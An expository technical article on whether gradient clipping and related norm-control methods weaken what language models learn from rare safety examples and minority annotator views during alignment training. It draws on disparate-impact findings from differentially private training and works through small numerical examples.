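# Gradient clipping, normalization and rare safety cases in alignment training

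## How training examples push on a model, and what norm control changes

Gradient clipping limits how far any single update can move a neural network during training. It is one of a family of methods, called norm control here, that shrink or rescale updates to keep training stable. It is standard in training large language models, where one oversized update can ruin a model that was learning well.

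*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that a privacy-preserving form of training that relies on clipping reduces accuracy more for underrepresented groups than for others. Developers also use clipping when they train language models to behave safely. The data for that training includes rare safety cases, which are uncommon types of example that matter for safety, such as an unusual harm. It also includes minority views, which are judgements that a smaller share of annotators hold and that need not be errors. Norm control may weaken what a model learns from either, but no published experiment appears to measure this directly on rare safety examples in preference training, so much of the argument has to rely on the mechanics of training.

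### How developers train a model to behave safely

Developers usually start with supervised tuning. They collect prompts with good responses, such as a dangerous request and a well-judged refusal, and train the model to predict the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this training uses the same penalty for wrong predictions as the model's original training on web text, but applies it only to the response.

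Other methods learn from comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The chosen and rejected responses form a preference pair. A reward model is a network that learns from many such pairs to give any response a score $r$. The usual version assumes that people prefer the chosen response with probability $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

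*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO gives a response a higher score the more likely the model has become to write it, compared with a frozen copy of the model from the start of training.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses. A reward model or an automatic check scores them, and the update makes responses that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. The common algorithms PPO and GRPO also cut off a token's gradient once its probability has moved past a limit. This "ratio clipping" is different from clipping a gradient's length.

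### From a loss to a step

All of these methods share a basic loop. A loss function assigns each training example $x_i$ a number that is large when the model, with parameters $\theta$, handles the example badly. The gradient $g_i$ of that loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and moving the parameters a little way against it lowers the loss on that example. Its length $\|g_i\|$, the gradient norm, measures how strongly the example pushes on the model. At each step the training code draws a random batch of $n$ examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters:

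$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\bar g, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. (Language-model training normally uses a more elaborate optimizer such as Adam, which also divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient size.)

Batches are fairly small at this stage. Lambert gives a batch size of 256 prompts for OLMo 2, a family of open models. If one training example in a thousand concerns some unusual harm, about 23% of random batches of that size contain at least one such example.

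Examples in the same batch also push with very different force. Their gradient norms can differ by orders of magnitude, according to *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022), and the small ones barely affect the average. For a preference pair, one source of the difference is easy to see. The gradient of the DPO loss contains the factor

$$\sigma(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}),$$

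which is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The reward-model loss has the same factor. So the size of the push depends on how wrong the model currently is about the example. That may or may not go together with the example being rare.

### Two places to clip

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed norm clipping for an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step and whose gradients occasionally explode. They pictured the loss as a landscape with a steep wall in it. A full-length step at the wall throws the parameters far across the valley, while a short step in the same direction leaves them somewhere useful. Their rule takes the gradient of the whole batch and, if its norm exceeds a threshold $C$, shortens it to length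 $C$. This is whole-batch clipping:

$$\hat g = \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\bar g\|}\right)\bar g$$

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, had a different aim. They wanted to bound the influence of any single record on the finished model, for privacy, and so they clipped every example's gradient before averaging. This is per-example clipping:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) g_i$$

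Their full method, DP-SGD, then adds random noise. In both formulas, the multiplier $\min(1, C/\|\cdot\|)$ is the clip factor, a number between 0 and 1. Abadi and colleagues remarked that clipping after the average is usually enough when training without privacy. That view has changed little since. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (Nobile and Grohs, 2026) describes a general consensus that code which builds up a large batch in pieces should clip once, at the end.

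To see the difference, suppose a batch has two examples, an ordinary one with gradient (1, 0) and a rare one with gradient (0, 4), and the threshold is 1.

| | Update | Length | Rare push : ordinary push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (0.50, 2.00) | 2.06 | 4 : 1 |
| Whole-batch clipping | (0.24, 0.97) | 1.00 | 4 : 1 |
| Per-example clipping | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 1 : 1 |

Whole-batch clipping shortens the batch gradient without changing its direction, while per-example clipping rotates it by about 31 degrees, away from the rare example's gradient.

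Changing a step's direction matters more than shortening it, because a larger learning rate can compensate for a short step but not for a misdirected one. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022) tested the two errors separately on a set of handwritten digits with few 8s. The model got 93.5% of the 8s right when they kept only the error in length that per-example clipping introduces, and 84.1% when they kept only the error in direction. Accuracy on the well-represented digit 2 differed much less between the two conditions, at 99.0% and 96.8% respectively.

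Whole-batch clipping can also bias training. It preserves the direction of each update but scales different batches by different factors. If the batches that exceed the threshold tend to be the ones containing a rare case, only their steps shrink, and the run as a whole gives the rare case less weight. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, proved a general result of this kind: with randomly drawn batches, clipped training may only get close to a point where the average gradient is zero, without settling there. How close it gets depends on the threshold and on how much gradients vary between batches.

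### What "underweighted" can mean

Both formulas amount to scaling each gradient by a multiplier $w_i$ and averaging the results. An example's effective weight is its average multiplier over training, relative to that of other examples. In the table, the rare example has an effective weight of 0.25 under per-example clipping and 1 under whole-batch clipping.

The second figure can drop over a full run. Suppose rare cases appear in 23% of batches, those batches always get the table's clip factor of 0.49, and no other batch exceeds the threshold. The rare cases then have an effective weight of about 0.55. This is an extreme case, because a single example among 256 would need an enormous gradient to shift the average that much.

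An effective weight below 1 means that an example has less influence than the loss function prescribes. People who worry about underweighting sometimes mean instead that the example has less influence than an ordinary one, which can be false even when its weight is below 1. In the two-example batch, raising the threshold to 2 and clipping each example separately halves the length of the rare gradient, but it still pushes twice as hard as the ordinary one. If per-example clipping uses the same threshold $C$ for every example, a clipped example never pushes less than the others in the batch, because it contributes a gradient of length $C$ and no example can contribute a longer one.

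*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tested severe clipping by setting the threshold at the smallest gradient norm recorded in a normal run, so nearly every gradient exceeded it. With clipping that severe, all examples push about equally hard on the model. Whether this is a problem depends on why the gradients differed in size before clipping. If a rare example had a large gradient because the model was badly wrong about it, clipping removes the extra push that would have corrected the mistake. If the gradient was large because somebody mislabelled the example, clipping helps by reducing the wrong label's influence.

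A category that supplies one example in a thousand may have little total influence even without clipping. In that case, the cause is a shortage of data rather than norm control.

### Three kinds of rarity

A harm can be rare simply because the dataset has few examples of it. This is the situation closest to the digit experiments.

In reinforcement learning, a behaviour can be rare because the model seldom produces it. If the model handles a type of request well only once in 500 attempts, training has almost nothing to reinforce, however many such requests the dataset contains. Norm control isn't the obvious explanation for a failure to learn in such cases, and *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that ratio clipping didn't affect problems the model failed to learn more than it affected others.

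An annotator's judgement can be unusual even when the prompt is common. The standard preference model has difficulty with such judgements even before any clipping. As Lambert explains, it gives each response one underlying score and treats people's choices as noisy readings of that score. A considered dissent therefore enters the loss in the same way as a careless click.

### What the worry needs

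Norm control weakens learning from rare cases only if those cases produce unusually large or irregular gradients, norm control shrinks those gradients more than others, and later training doesn't make up for the reduction.

There is some evidence that rare examples produce large gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a digit classifier on 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. At first the average gradient for the 8s had a norm of 12, against less than 3 for the well-represented digits. They used no clipping or noise, and the gap closed quickly. After ten passes through the data, all the norms were below 1.

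Results for language models look less clear-cut. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured per-example gradient norms on Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions. The largest came from tasks with short answers, where the target was much terser than a chat model's usual output. This suggests that a large gradient is a poor indicator of an important example, but because the data was benign, we can't infer how large the gradients of rare harmful examples would be.

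Large gradients were also bad for safety in this setting. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on the fifth of examples with the largest gradient norms, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with a rise to 5.8% for examples near the median norm. On data like this, shrinking the largest gradients might help safety a little, though Bach and colleagues report that clipping alone was not enough.

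Whether norm control shrinks the relevant gradients depends on where the code clips and how often the norm exceeds the threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that batch gradients in supervised tuning have norms of 0.1 to 1.0, so the usual threshold of 1.0 rarely takes effect, while norms in reinforcement learning vary far more. But in the experiments in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), where one model learned to match another's outputs, the norm exceeded 1.0 at most training steps.

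The claim about later training is probably the least well documented. Ordinary clipping discards whatever lies above the threshold. *U-Clip* (2023) proposed carrying the discarded part over to the next step, which reduces the bias that otherwise accumulates. Even with ordinary clipping, an example that the model still gets wrong keeps a high loss, so it pushes on the model again the next time it comes up. But it may not come up often. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned for three passes through the data, so a rare example would come up only three times.

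### Why the effect would be hard to notice

Developers mostly watch average loss and average safety scores. Suppose one test prompt in a thousand involves a particular harm, and the model goes from always handling those prompts well to always handling them badly. The average score falls by 0.1 percentage points, which looks like noise.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found a similar effect in models they trained to predict the next word in Reddit posts. The private models used a narrower vocabulary and did worse for people with moderately large vocabularies. Overall accuracy for the private models was still above 18%, compared with 18.3% for the ordinary model, because popular words account for most correct predictions.

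Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on rare cases falls. Nobile and Grohs found that switching from whole-batch to per-example clipping raised an image classifier's test accuracy from 58.8% to 64.6%, and a gain of that size could easily hide a loss on a few unusual kinds of picture. Detecting such a loss would require scoring each rare category separately, with enough test cases in each to tell a real drop from chance.

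## Clipping each example separately and the disparate-impact findings

The best evidence that clipping can hurt rare groups comes from research on privacy. A trained model can leak information about individual records in its training data, and differential privacy is a mathematical limit on that leak. A training method $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

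$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means that one record can affect the outcome less, so privacy is stronger. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail.

### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD meets this definition by adding two operations to the ordinary training loop. At each step the training code does the following:

1. It draws a random batch of examples.
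2. It computes the gradient $g_i$ of each example separately.
3. It clips each gradient, multiplying it by $\min(1, C/\|g_i\|)$.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum.
5. It divides by the batch size and moves the parameters.

Separate bookkeeping adds up the privacy cost of all the steps, which gives the final $\epsilon$.

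The noise has to hide the largest contribution any one record can make, which clipping caps at $C$. Doubling this threshold therefore doubles the noise, so developers who want privacy have a reason to keep $C$ low. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) reports that the original recipe suggests setting $C$ at the median of the observed gradient norms, which would shrink the gradients of about half of all examples. Developers who add no noise don't face this trade-off and can use a much higher threshold.

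### Where private training lost accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared private and ordinary models on several tasks. In one, the models classified the gender of faces after training on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. They also trained a model to estimate age and split the results into 72 subgroups by age, gender and skin colour. The subgroups with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training tended to lose the most accuracy under private training.

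They also trained models to judge whether tweets were positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Again, the smaller group lost much more. The test was fairly artificial because the researchers sped up training by giving most tweets an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect.

Their last image task was to sort photographs of plants and animals into eight classes of 1,119 to 20,574 images. The private model nearly matched the ordinary one on large classes but did significantly worse on small ones. Reptiles were an exception, as both models classified them well even though they were relatively rare in the training data.

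In all of these comparisons the private model had both clipping and noise, so the results can't show how much damage clipping does by itself.

### The digit experiment

To separate the two, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the digit classifier described earlier, which is fast to train and whose training data included only 500 images of the 8. They chose the 8 as the rare digit because an ordinary model misclassifies it most often, usually as a 9 or a 3. The network had 431,000 parameters and trained for 60 passes through the data in batches of 256. The clipping threshold was 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8.

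| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Gradient norm for the 8s |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 97% | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 passes |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 passes |
| Noise only | 93% | high at first, then a quick fall |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | up to 170, still 110 after 60 passes |

Accuracy on the well-represented digits hardly moved. It was 99% under ordinary training and 98% with both clipping and noise.

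Clipping alone and noise alone each lower accuracy on the 8s by 4 points, but together they lower it by 20, so 12 of the 20 points come from the combination. This is probably because a random batch of 256 contains only two or three 8s. After clipping, each contributes a gradient no longer than 1, so together they add at most 2 or 3 to the sum. The noise in any given direction has a standard deviation of 0.8, which is large enough to obscure a contribution that small. The 250 or so other examples can add far more, so the same noise barely affects them.

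Without clipping, the gradients of the 8s are large enough to stand out from the noise. Clipping makes their contribution small, but without noise it is steady and accumulates over thousands of steps. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conjecture much the same explanation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later developed a theory of DP-SGD on data with many rare examples in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*. In their theory, too, clipping and noise jointly impair what a network learns from those examples.

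Larger batches narrowed the gap between the digits by diluting the noise, but they also weakened privacy. Longer training didn't close the gap. With only 50 images of the digit 8, the private model couldn't learn it at all.

### Clipping without noise

Alignment training normally adds no privacy noise, so the relevant result is the fall in accuracy on the rare digit from 97% to 93%. That fall more than doubled the error rate, from 3% to 7%. But ordinary training choices can matter as much. Xu and colleagues also trained on 500 images of the 8, with a lower learning rate, and got 92.9% of the 8s right with neither clipping nor noise. Esipova and colleagues got 84.3% without clipping in their own version of the experiment. These unclipped baselines differ by more than 4 points.

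It is perhaps more surprising that clipping did so little harm, since a gradient of length 116 keeps less than 1% of its length when the threshold is 1. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) suggests an explanation. It found that individual gradients from the same class tend to point in similar directions, while those from different classes tend to be at right angles. The clipped gradients from a rare class therefore still add up, and those from other classes mostly don't cancel them, so the model still learns the rare class, but more slowly.

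This protection disappears if the majority and the minority pull the same parameters in opposite directions. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with no noise. A model with a single parameter $\mu$ has to learn the average of a dataset in which 60% of the points lie near 0 and 40% near 1, so the right answer is 0.4. Without clipping, each point pulls $\mu$ towards itself with a force equal to its distance from $\mu$. The example uses a common kind of clipping in which the threshold adapts to the gradients, and here the threshold shrank towards zero. Eventually every point in the minority pulled with the same tiny force, the larger group outweighed them, and the estimate went to 0.

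A fixed threshold produces a milder version of the same bias. If $C$ is below 0.6, the estimate settles where the unclipped pull of the majority balances the clipped pull of the minority:

$$0.6\,\mu = 0.4\,C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu = \tfrac{2}{3}C.$$

With $C = 0.3$, for instance, the model learns 0.2, which is half the correct value.

How much damage clipping does by itself therefore seems to depend on whether rare examples compete with common ones. An unusual harm that resembles nothing else in the data may be like the digit 8. A minority view about a common kind of prompt seems closer to the toy example, because the majority's labels push the same response in the opposite direction. These comparisons are inferences, since neither experiment involved a language model.

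### Group size or gradient size?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attributed their results mainly to group size. A small group has few training examples, so the model learns the group slowly, the group's gradients stay large, and clipping shrinks them more.

Xu and colleagues reproduced the digit result and found a larger effect, with accuracy on the 8s falling from 92.9% to about 25%. But when they predicted income and occupation from census records, the smaller group was not always the one harmed.

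| Dataset | Men | Women | Points lost, men | Points lost, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 | 14,695 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Adult, balanced | 14,000 | 14,000 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 30,147 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Dutch, unbalanced | 30,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 | 24.0 |

In the original Adult data, women were the smaller group but lost less accuracy than men. In the original Dutch data, the groups were about equal in size, but men lost three times as much accuracy as women. Low accuracy in the ordinary model doesn't explain the Dutch result either, because that model was slightly more accurate on men than on women. Group size clearly has some effect, though, because when Xu and colleagues removed two thirds of the Dutch women, women lost far more accuracy than men.

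They concluded that large gradients are the direct cause. Gradients can be large for several reasons, including small group size and data that is harder for the model to fit. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) supports this account by measuring each group's gradient norm before and after clipping. Clipping removed more of the gradient for groups that started with larger gradients, and the model performed worse on those groups.

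Xu and colleagues also derived a bound on the error that a simplified version of DP-SGD introduces into a group's average gradient. For a group with $b_k$ examples in the batch, the error is at most

$$\frac{C}{\epsilon\, b_k} + \frac{1}{b_k}\sum_{i=1}^{b_k} \max(0, \|g_i\| - C).$$

The left-hand term comes from noise and grows as the group shrinks. The right-hand term is the average length that clipping removes from the group's gradients, so it depends on how large those gradients are, and group size affects it only by changing how large they are. In training without noise, the left-hand term is zero, so there is no direct penalty for being a small group.

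Group size can still matter without noise, because clipping each example's gradient also limits the group's total influence. If each gradient is clipped to norm $C$, the clipped gradients from a group of $n$ examples sum to a norm of at most $nC$ in one pass through the data, however wrong the model is about that group. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about private training, where the updates from other groups can overwhelm those from an extremely small one.

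A large gradient can be a result of poor learning as well as a cause, which weakens the gradient-size explanation. In the original Adult data, the average gradient norm at the end of ordinary training was 0.08 for men and 0.11 for women. After private training, it was 0.41 for men and 0.12 for women. The men's gradients were large partly because private training had left the model worse at predicting for men. Clipping can create a loop in which the model learns slowly from a group's examples, so their gradients stay large and clipping keeps removing most of their length.

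In later tests, the harm also varied by dataset. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, compared private and ordinary models on six datasets. The private models were less accurate overall on all six, but the accuracy gap between groups grew significantly on only four. One of the exceptions was a task that predicts employment for people with and without difficulty seeing, two groups of very unequal size.

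Demelius and colleagues were responding to a 2023 paper by de Oliveira and colleagues, which argued that the disparity mostly comes from reusing settings, such as the learning rate, that suit ordinary training. They found that tuning the settings for private training narrowed the accuracy gap on three of the six datasets and removed the extra gap on one. Tuning the clipping threshold alone did not help consistently. So poor settings explain some of the published harm, but probably not all of it.

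### Splitting the harm into clipping and noise

In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021) measured harm to a group by its excess loss, which is its expected loss under private training minus its loss under the best non-private model. They then worked out how much a single private training step adds to the loss of group $a$ compared with an ordinary step.

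Let $g_a$ be the group's average gradient, $\bar g$ the batch gradient without clipping, and $\hat g$ the batch gradient after per-example clipping. Let $H_a$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the group's loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter's gradient. The extra loss is then approximately the sum of two parts:

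$$\text{clipping:}\quad \eta\, g_a \cdot \mathbb{E}[\bar g - \hat g] \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g^{\top} H_a \hat g - \bar g^{\top} H_a \bar g\big]$$

$$\text{noise:}\quad \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, s^2\, \mathrm{Tr}(H_a)$$

The first term in the clipping part depends on $\bar g - \hat g$, the vector that clipping removed. If that vector points in the same direction as the group's own gradient, clipping reduced the group's progress. The rest of the clipping part is a curvature correction that is small when the learning rate is small.

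Noise is equally likely to push the parameters in any direction, so to a first approximation its average effect on the loss is zero. The harm comes from curvature, because a random step raises the loss more, on average, for a group whose loss curves sharply. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)$ measures the total curvature for group $a$.

Logistic regression is a simple case that shows which groups are vulnerable. An example with input vector $x$, label $y$ and predicted probability $p$ has the gradient $(p - y)x$. A group with larger inputs has larger gradients, so clipping shortens them more, even if the group has many examples. The curvature of the loss is $p(1-p)\|x\|^2$, which is highest when $p$ is near one half, so noise does the most damage to examples near the boundary between the two classes.

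Tran and colleagues concluded that large gradient norms contribute to the disparity caused by clipping more than underrepresentation does. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) presents a theory of small neural networks in which feature size, clipping and data imbalance each contribute to the disparity.

### Length and direction

Esipova and colleagues thought that the clipping part still mixed two errors. Per-example clipping usually shortens the batch gradient (a magnitude error) and can also rotate it (a direction error). They split the change into two stages, first shortening the original gradient to its clipped length and then rotating it to its clipped direction.

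The earlier two-example batch illustrates the difference, with an ordinary example whose gradient is (1, 0), a rare one whose gradient is (0, 4) and a threshold of 1. The table shows how much each update reduces each example's loss per unit of learning rate, approximated to first order by the dot product of the update with the example's gradient.

| | Update | Progress on ordinary example | Progress on rare example |
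|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (0.50, 2.00) | 0.50 | 8.00 |
| Magnitude error only | (0.17, 0.69) | 0.17 | 2.74 |
| Direction error only | (1.46, 1.46) | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| Per-example clipping | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The magnitude error slows both examples by 66%. This is a larger loss for the rare example than the direction error causes, but nearly tripling the learning rate would undo it completely. The direction error changes the balance between the examples, which no learning rate can restore. Even at full length, the rotated update makes 27% less progress on the rare example and almost three times as much on the ordinary one.

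In the digit test described earlier, which used no noise, Esipova and colleagues got 93.5% accuracy on the rare 8s with magnitude error only and 84.1% with direction error only. The average loss on the 8s differed even more, at 0.005 in the magnitude run and 0.518 in the direction run. These are probably losses on the training images, since a model that misclassifies 6.5% of images can't have an average loss as low as 0.005 on the same images. If so, the model with only magnitude error eventually fitted the rare digits it was trained on, while the model with only direction error did not.

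They also checked how well the theory predicted harm on the Adult data. Tran and colleagues had used gradient norms to derive a lower bound on the gap in clipping harm between two groups. The bound was negative at every step, so it could not show that clipping harmed one group more. A bound based on the angles between gradients closely tracked the gap in direction error. In that analysis, large gradients make a direction error worse, but they create little disparity if clipping does not change the direction.

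The digit test is still only moderate evidence. The comparison doesn't include a run with neither error, so it can't show how much each one reduces accuracy. The direction-only run also took full-length steps in the wrong direction, whereas real per-example clipping takes shorter ones. The researchers acknowledge that the split between the two errors isn't unique, because one could rotate the gradient first and shorten it afterwards.

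Xu and colleagues' results suggest that magnitude error can also be serious if it isn't corrected. When they raised the threshold on the digit task from 1 to 5 and increased the noise in proportion, private training reduced accuracy on the 8s by 11 points instead of 68. For any gradient that exceeds both thresholds, this is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by five, so much of the original damage may have come from steps that were too short. But the higher threshold also left more gradients unclipped, and the 8s still lost far more accuracy than the 2s, which lost 1.5 points.

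Demelius and colleagues tested a variant of DP-SGD that Esipova and colleagues had designed to preserve the gradient's direction. It did not reliably reduce the disparity across datasets and settings.

### What carries over to whole-batch clipping

Within a step, whole-batch clipping shortens the update without changing its direction. In the two-example batch, it cuts progress on both examples by 51%, and roughly doubling the learning rate restores that progress.

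Zhao and colleagues' toy example also has a different result under whole-batch clipping. If every batch contains the full dataset, the average gradient is zero only at the correct answer of 0.4. Clipping can slow the approach to 0.4, but it can't change the endpoint, however low the threshold is.

If Esipova and colleagues are right that direction error causes most of the disparity, the DP-SGD findings are weak evidence about the usual form of clipping in alignment training. They would apply more readily if large gradients were enough by themselves to cause the harm. The closest match in this literature is probably the magnitude-only run, which, like the usual form of clipping, kept each batch's direction and shortened some batches' gradients more than others. Its accuracy was 93.5% on the 8s and 99.0% on the 2s, compared with 92.9% and 99.0% for Xu and colleagues' unclipped model. The two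 experiments may have used different settings, but these results show no sign of a large loss of accuracy on the rare digit, 8.

The argument is weaker when batches are small. With one example per batch, whole-batch and per-example clipping are the same operation. When a batch has only a few examples, a single rare one can easily push the batch's gradient norm over the threshold, which makes the bias across batches described earlier more likely.

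### Rare examples and outliers

*Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that batch-level clipping preserves the direction of the update, even when one example with an extremely large gradient dominates it. The paper studied image models that keep updating themselves on the inputs they receive after deployment. The average gain from this adaptation was only 0.1% across four methods, and adding per-example clipping without noise raised it to 4.1%.

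Per-example clipping helps in such cases for the same reason that it can hurt rare groups. Xu and colleagues accept that clipping may make a model more robust to outliers, but add that "examples in the minority group are not outliers" and that training shouldn't ignore them. Clipping can't distinguish the two, because the clip factor depends only on the gradient's length.

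## Clipping the whole batch, the standard practice in alignment training

Developers who fine-tune language models nearly always clip whole batches, usually at a threshold of 1.0. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source tool that trains models on preference pairs, gives 1.0 as the default. SBERT's *Training Arguments* gives the same default for a library that trains models to represent text as vectors. NVIDIA's *nemo_microservices.types.customization.dpo_parameters*, a reference page for fine-tuning software, lists thresholds of 0.5 to 5.0 as typical and recommends lowering the threshold if training is unstable.

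Published recipes follow the same convention. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting two open models to Cantonese with a clipping threshold of 1.0 from continued pre-training through reinforcement learning. Nobile and Grohs also trained a small GPT-2 model with a threshold of 1.0, which OpenAI had used for a model of that size.

A threshold of 1 can be strict or have no effect, depending on the loss function, the model and the batch size. The Cantonese project used the same threshold for supervised tuning and preference training, although gradient norms were about a hundred times as large in preference training.

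### How much weight a rare pair keeps

Whole-batch clipping multiplies every gradient in a batch by the same clip factor. An example's average multiplier is therefore the expected clip factor of the batches that contain it:

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\bar g_B\|}\right) \;\Big|\; i \in B\right]$$

Here $B$ is a randomly drawn batch and $\bar g_B$ is its average gradient. The effective weight of a rare pair is $w_{\text{rare}} / w_{\text{ordinary}}$.

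Suppose a developer trains by plain gradient descent with a threshold of 1, and rare pairs make up 1% of the data. A batch has a norm of 0.8 if it contains no rare pair and 2 if it contains at least one. Clipping then halves the gradient of every batch with a rare pair and leaves the others alone, so a rare pair's average multiplier is 0.5. An ordinary pair keeps its full gradient only if none of the other $n-1$ pairs in its batch is rare, which has probability $0.99^{\,n-1}$. So

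$$w_{\text{ordinary}} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.99^{\,n-1}, \qquad \frac{w_{\text{rare}}}{w_{\text{ordinary}}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.99^{\,n-1}}.$$

| Batch size | Batches with a rare pair | Average multiplier, ordinary pair | Effective weight, rare pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 28% | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 128 | 72% | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 512 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 |

With one pair per batch, clipping shrinks only the rare pairs' gradients. With 512, almost every batch includes a rare pair, so clipping halves nearly all gradients, and doubling the learning rate would undo the effect. Hugging Face's default is eight pairs per GPU, so a developer using the default settings on a single GPU is near the top of the table. Rarer categories need larger batches for the same protection. If one pair in a thousand is rare, a batch size of 512 gives an effective weight of only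 0.63.

The example holds the norms fixed to isolate the effect of batch size. In practice, a single pair has less effect on the average as the batch grows. If the rare gradient is at right angles to the rest, it needs a length of about 59 to raise the norm of a 32-pair batch from 0.8 to 2, and about 940 to do so in a 512-pair batch. A typical batch of 512 contains about five rare pairs. If each of their gradients has a length of 59, the batch norm is only about 0.99, just under the threshold, even when they all point the same way. Clipping therefore probably affects rare pairs in large batches less than the table suggests.

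### A large gradient still dominates its own batch

In the 32-pair batch, the rare pair contributes a component of length 1.84 to the average gradient, and the 31 ordinary pairs together contribute one of length 0.78. Clipping halves both, so the rare pair still sets most of the step's direction. The ordinary pairs' contribution is reduced because they share a batch with the rare pair.

That is useful if the rare pair is labeled correctly and harmful if it isn't. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* compares the two kinds of clipping on a task where large gradients seem to have been harmful. The image classifier processed corrupted photographs in batches of 64 and updated itself to make its predictions more confident.

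| Treatment | Threshold | Share affected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | none | 59.7% |
| Whole-batch clipping | 1 | 84% of batches | 59.8% |
| Whole-batch clipping | 10 | 1.5% of batches | 57.5% |
| Per-example clipping | 1 | all images | 64.9% |
| Per-example clipping | 10 | 21% of images | 64.0% |
| Discarding images above the threshold | 10 | 21% of images | 64.4% |

Whole-batch clipping never helped by more than 0.1 points, while per-example clipping added about 5. (The 57.5% is odd, because clipping so few batches should have little effect. The learning rate may have differed.) Discarding the images with large gradients worked about as well as clipping them, so the model evidently had little to learn from those images. The benefit was much smaller for some other adaptation methods, and only 0.1 points for one.

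The adapting classifier had no labels, so a large gradient was not evidence that it had made a mistake. In preference training, a large gradient on a pair often is evidence of a mistake, and if the pair's label is right, the model benefits when that pair dominates its batch.

### Where clipped training settles

A low effective weight can do more than slow learning down. It can also change the model that training eventually produces. Clipped training may stop short of the point where the average gradient is zero. Under a standard assumption about the noise in gradients, Koloskova and colleagues proved that the size of the remaining gradient is at most proportional to

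$$\min\left(\sigma, \frac{\sigma^2}{C}\right),$$

plus terms that disappear with smaller steps and longer training. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient that each step uses. They also constructed loss functions for which the remaining gradient really is about this large, so a better proof couldn't remove the error. A smaller learning rate doesn't help either, since it reduces the random jitter in training but not the bias. Raising the threshold does help. So do larger batches, because averaging $n$ independent examples divides $\sigma^2$ by $n$.

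Their proof uses a model with one parameter and two kinds of example, and it is easy to follow with round numbers. Suppose 99% of examples pull the parameter $x$ towards 0 and 1% pull it towards 10, each with a force equal to its distance from $x$. The right answer is the average, 0.1. With a threshold of 1 and one example per batch, clipping cuts the pull of a rare example from almost 10 to 1. Training settles where the two pulls balance:

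$$0.99\,x = 0.01 \times 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \approx 0.01.$$

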